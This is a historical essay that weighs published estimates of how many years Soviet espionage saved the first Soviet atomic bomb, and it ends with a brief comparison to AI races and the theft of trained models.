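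Soviet scientists would then have had to make implosion work. Los Alamos took about a year after it gave up the plutonium gun, but it had already done some research on implosion and had a far larger staff. In 1947 KB-11 had 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians. If they had found the problem that year and taken three times as long as Los Alamos, they would have had a design in 1950. If they had missed it until the chemical plant delivered plutonium in early 1949, even finishing in 1951 would have been fast. They might still have been ready by August 1949, but only if they had found the problem early and then worked very quickly.

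Still, the delay could not have lasted indefinitely, because the Soviet Union was also building plants to enrich uranium. Holloway thinks that the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun if the enriched uranium had come sooner. Designers who had made no progress on implosion could still have tested a gun as soon as they had enough enriched uranium. Holloway dates the first highly enriched uranium to 1951, and Chernyshev writes that engineers had mastered gaseous diffusion by 1950. This suggests a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952 at the latest, if enrichment had kept to the same schedule without intelligence. It might not have, since many of the stolen reports dealt with enrichment. But the Smyth Report also described gaseous diffusion, and Shamberg credits that report with the Soviet decision to make diffusion the main method. The hardest part was getting thousands of machines to run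 together, which the engineers had to work out for themselves.

It is harder to say whether the spies also helped the Soviet Union get plutonium sooner. They certainly influenced Kurchatov's choices. Chernyshev writes that Kurchatov decided to concentrate on plutonium in 1943, after learning that Fermi's reactor had worked, and calls the decision extremely risky. Kurchatov also had to choose a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The British preferred heavy water. A heavy-water reactor needs ten to fifteen times less uranium than a graphite reactor like Fermi's, which must have been attractive in a country with so little uranium. But the Soviet Union had hardly any heavy water either, and as the reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out, a graphite reactor needed far more uranium than Kurchatov could get.

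Kurchatov's choice of graphite was a good one. A separate laboratory finished the first Soviet heavy-water reactor only in April 1949, by which time the graphite production reactor was running again after repairs. The heavy-water work would no doubt have gone faster as the main effort, but it probably would not have produced plutonium by that summer.

He might well have chosen graphite without the spies. Soviet physicists had studied chain reactions in uranium and carbon before the war. By the end of 1945 they could also read in the Smyth Report that the American production reactors used graphite, and design work on the Soviet one did not begin until March 1946. An earlier start on the experimental reactor was of limited use while there was no uranium for it. If the project would have had its wartime laboratory even without the spies, the intelligence probably saved months on the plutonium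 rather than years. If it would have begun only after Hiroshima, the intelligence saved more, because the German uranium would have arrived before there was a reactor design. In either case, if the bomb design would have been ready after the plutonium without the spies, as seems likely, the time saved on plutonium did not bring the test forward.

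## The published estimates and how far to trust them

Most estimates of the time espionage saved fall between one and three years. These are judgments rather than calculations. They do not all cover the same spies, and some rely on the same witnesses.

### Holloway's 1951 or 1952

The estimate with the most research behind it comes from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, which appeared in 1994. According to the summary in Carnegie Quarterly, "the best estimates" were that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Counting from the actual test:

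29 August 1949 to the start of 1951 = 16 months

29 August 1949 to the end of 1952 = 40 months

Holloway's dates imply that the spies saved between 16 and 40 months. The usual figure of "one to two years" covers only the lowest third of that range. The midpoint is 28 months, which would put the first Soviet test without espionage at the turn of 1951 and 1952.

Holloway interviewed Khariton, Flerov and Andrei Sakharov, who later worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and twice visited the closed town where KB-11 had its laboratories. He finished the book before the Russian government released most of its files, but he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in 2018 that they would have changed some things and not the fundamental story. That is a reason to trust his account of what happened, but no file could confirm his date of 1951 or 1952 for a Soviet bomb built without espionage. He seems to have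 been passing on informed opinion, since he attributed the date to "best estimates."

Holloway also says only that the Soviet Union *could* have had a bomb by then, not that it would have. The project had already missed its own deadlines with the spies' help. Without them it might well have missed 1951 or 1952 too, in which case the spies saved more time than the subtraction suggests. Read literally, his estimate removes only the intelligence about the American bomb and leaves Kurchatov with the MAUD report and his wartime laboratory.

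The prospect of a gun-type uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952 gives his dates some support, although the spies had also helped with enrichment.

### Khariton's two or three years

Khariton's estimate falls inside Holloway's range. In 1993 he told Higgins that the stolen American plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years", which implies that without them the first test would have taken place between August 1951 and August 1952. His estimate does not independently confirm Holloway's dates, because he was one of Holloway's most important witnesses and his opinion may be among the "best estimates".

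Few people were better placed to judge than Khariton, who had read the intelligence, knew how far his colleagues had got with their own design in 1945, and ran the work on RDS-1. But he was recalling decisions made almost half a century earlier. He also knew much more about designing the bomb than about making the plutonium for it, so he may have been estimating only how much longer his designers would have needed. If so, we should subtract up to seven months from his estimate, because the design seems to have been ready seven months before the plutonium parts. That would leave a saving of roughly 17 to 29 months.

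Khariton's figure is two or three years, but copying saved only one year according to the publications Shamberg cites. Both could be right if the one-year figure covers only the delay from not having the blueprint, and Khariton also counted the time his designers would have needed to discover that a plutonium gun would fail.

### What officials said in Washington

American officials were offering estimates four decades earlier. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported his estimate in New Zealand, and writers on Fuchs still use it. The estimate covered Fuchs alone. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This was a fair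 description of what Fuchs could have told Moscow, but Dean could not say how much of it Soviet physicists already knew or how long they would have taken to find out the rest.

Five months later, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet atomic energy program "by 18 months as a minimum". It gave no maximum. The four were Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May, a British physicist, had worked in Canada and given a Soviet officer samples of uranium. Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, had also worked in Canada and disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950.

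The 18-month estimate is hard to apply to the first Soviet test because it counts Pontecorvo. The staff ranked him second only to Fuchs, while admitting that he might have passed on nothing before he fled. He fled a year after the test, so anything he told the Soviets after that came too late to hasten it. The reactor he knew best used heavy water, unlike the one that made the plutonium for RDS-1. The staff counted him because they wanted to know how dangerous the Soviet Union would be if war came in 1951, not when it could first test a bomb. They did not count Hall because they used only information they could publish, and the evidence against him was in the secret Venona cables.

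They based the number on the argument that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. But the same information need not save two countries the same amount of time. The Americans had a good supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo, so they could have turned faster research into faster production, whereas Kurchatov had the research results but hardly any uranium.

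Dean and the committee also had a reason to favor a large number. In the foreword to the study, the committee's staff wrote that nobody was known to have spied successfully on the American program since mid-1946. Congress created both the committee and Dean's commission that year. The more wartime spies had contributed, the less badly the surprise of the 1949 Soviet test reflected on the people now in charge. The estimate of 18 months could still be right, and it is close to the bottom of Holloway's range.

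Later, the claim that espionage saved the Soviet program about two years circulated without a clear author. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists repeated it, citing "some estimates", and attributed the time saved to May, Fuchs and perhaps ten other, unidentified scientists. It is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the contribution of ten unknown people.

### Historians who go higher or lower

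The highest estimate comes from Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (1999), a history of the decoded cables. They write that Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass gave the Soviet Union the bomb "several years sooner" and at a substantially lower cost. With less successful espionage, it might not have had one until after Stalin's death in March 1953. That would mean espionage saved just over three and a half years, slightly above Holloway's range.

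Much of their larger argument depends on this date. They doubt that Stalin would have backed the North Korean invasion of 1950 without a bomb, and they think that a Soviet bomb under one of his successors would have frightened the world less. A delay of less than a year would have left Stalin without a bomb at the time of the invasion, but keeping it from him altogether would have taken a much longer delay, which they give no calculation to support. Soviet designers would have had to fail at implosion for years, and the enriched uranium for a gun-type bomb would also have had to come late. That could have happened, but it assumes a pessimistic view of Soviet physics.

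Haynes and Klehr argued against the view, common among academic historians by the 1980s, that Soviet espionage in America had been minor. The cables refute that view. They are evidence of what the spies sent to Moscow, but not of how long Kurchatov's people would have taken to work it out themselves.

In his 2017 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Haynes said that Soviet physicists understood the theory and that espionage gave them practical knowledge of which methods worked, so they did not have to repeat the Americans' failed approaches. He concluded that they built the bomb in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. But the Soviet crash program took about as long as the Manhattan Project. Holloway said that, like the American project, it "pursued every path", so it skipped fewer alternatives than Haynes implies. Haynes may still be right that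 the spies saved a great deal of money, because the work they made unnecessary would have cost money even if it had not delayed the test.

At the other extreme, Wellerstein said in a 2013 interview for Manhattan Project Voices that he was not "100% sure" espionage had saved very much time. His reason was how Beria used the intelligence. Beria would give the same problem to two teams that did not know about each other, and call them together if their answers differed. He also had American results rewritten as the work of a Soviet laboratory nobody had heard of, and asked his scientists what they thought of them. Wellerstein calls this "a very slow way of using information". In the comments under his 2015 article, he added that the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work, and that most of the work of building a bomb is making the fissile material.

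Wellerstein's argument is a good reason to distrust any estimate that assumes Soviet physicists could use stolen results without checking them. It is less persuasive about the warning against building a gun-type plutonium bomb. That warning could have saved a year or more even if they repeated every American measurement.

Gordin gives no number, but his emphasis on uranium and heavy industry suggests that the spies played a modest role. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, took a similar view in an interview published by the National Security Archive. He said that the spies had given the Soviets "a leg up" but that production was still a formidable task. He put a number on only one saving, about a year from the uranium oxide found in Germany, which was not obtained through espionage.

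| Who | Time saved | Whose spying | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 1950 | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs | An official's judgment |
| Joint Committee staff, 1951 | At least 18 months, for the whole program | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May, Greenglass | Staff judgment and a comparison with the American project |
| Khariton, 1993 | 2 to 3 years | Sources of the stolen American plans | A participant's judgment |
| Holloway, 1994 | 16 to 40 months | All intelligence about the American bomb | "Best estimates", in a history based on interviews and archives |
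| Haynes and Klehr, 1999 | "Several years", possibly over 3½ | Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass | Historians' judgment; the cables document the spying |
| Wellerstein, 2013 | Perhaps not very much | All the spies | A historian's judgment of how Beria used the material |

### The Russian quarrel over credit

Khariton gave his estimate during a public dispute. In the early 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers began to claim that espionage, not science, had produced the bomb. Many scientists on the project had only just learned how much information had come from abroad. For decades officials had dismissed talk of Fuchs as "imperialist propaganda". Khariton had known otherwise and had not told the other scientists, which Holloway remembers as awkward.

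Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov answered the veterans in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. According to *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they wholly rejected the idea that Soviet scientists deserved little credit for the first bomb, and pointed to the work that Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941. Their own history of the project, *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993), appeared in the same issue. It was hard to write because the Soviet Union had kept no historical record of the project and only fragments were available. Shamberg, writing a few years later, also complained of publications that presented KGB spies as the fathers of the bomb, and he preferred the accounts of people who had built it.

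Khariton could firmly defend the physicists and still admit that the spies had saved two or three years, because how much earlier the bomb came is a different question from who made it. The crash program took four years. If it would have taken six or seven without the stolen plans, the spies shortened it by between a third and a little over two-fifths. Soviet scientists, engineers and laborers still had to do four years of work, and on Khariton's estimate they would have finished the job without any spies. Saving two or three years does not establish the much stronger claim the veterans needed, that there would have been no Soviet bomb without them or that the physicists had merely followed instructions.

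The veterans were right that RDS-1 was essentially an American design. Some of them also claimed credit for the hydrogen bomb, with much less justification, and this angered Khariton most. He told Higgins that the spies had supplied American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but that these were "all wrong". Holloway's research supports him. As the reviewer in The New York Review of Books explains, the ideas that Fuchs reported were misleading, and the device that Soviet scientists tested in August 1953 used a different principle from the American one. That success shows that they could design a difficult weapon without a blueprint. But it doesn't help much in estimating when they would have built an atomic bomb without espionage, since by 1953 they already had reactors, an experienced weapons laboratory and several successful tests.

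The intelligence veterans and the physicists both had a stake in how much credit espionage received. The Soviet state had just collapsed, and the bomb was one of the achievements that people in its former republics could still take some pride in. A share of the credit would let the veterans show that their service had done the country some good. The physicists had built their careers on the bomb. Khariton was three times a Hero of Socialist Labor, the highest civilian award, and still had the use of a private railway carriage.

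Khariton's estimate of two or three years deserves more weight than the same estimate from a retired spy, because a low figure would have suited Khariton better. But he also had something to gain, since acknowledging the spies' help with the first bomb made him more believable when he denied that they had helped with the hydrogen bomb. He was also grateful to Fuchs, whom he called "a great man" and regretted never having been able to thank.

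### Comparisons with AI

Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the Soviet case, mostly as a lesson about races and forecasts. Gordin applies it to predictions of artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thinks the Americans of 1945 had the easier task, because they were watching one rival and a technology they had already built. Today's forecasters are watching many competing organizations that keep their own secrets, and have not agreed on what would count as general intelligence. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the Soviet-American race with the present one, citing the same rivalry with a communist power, the same leaks from the leading laboratories, and computing power as a major bottleneck.

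The comparison works best for stolen research. A rival who learns how a company trained its model still needs enough chips to train one, much as Kurchatov still needed plutonium after he had the description of Fat Man. The comparison works badly for the theft of a trained model, which is a file of numbers that a thief can copy and use as soon as he finds computers to run it on. Fuchs could deliver nothing like that. The nearest equivalent would have been a smuggled bomb with the plutonium inside, which would have given the Soviets only one weapon. The two or three years that Khariton thought he had gained therefore don't show how much time a stolen model would save, although a thief who could run the model but not train its successor would soon fall behind again.
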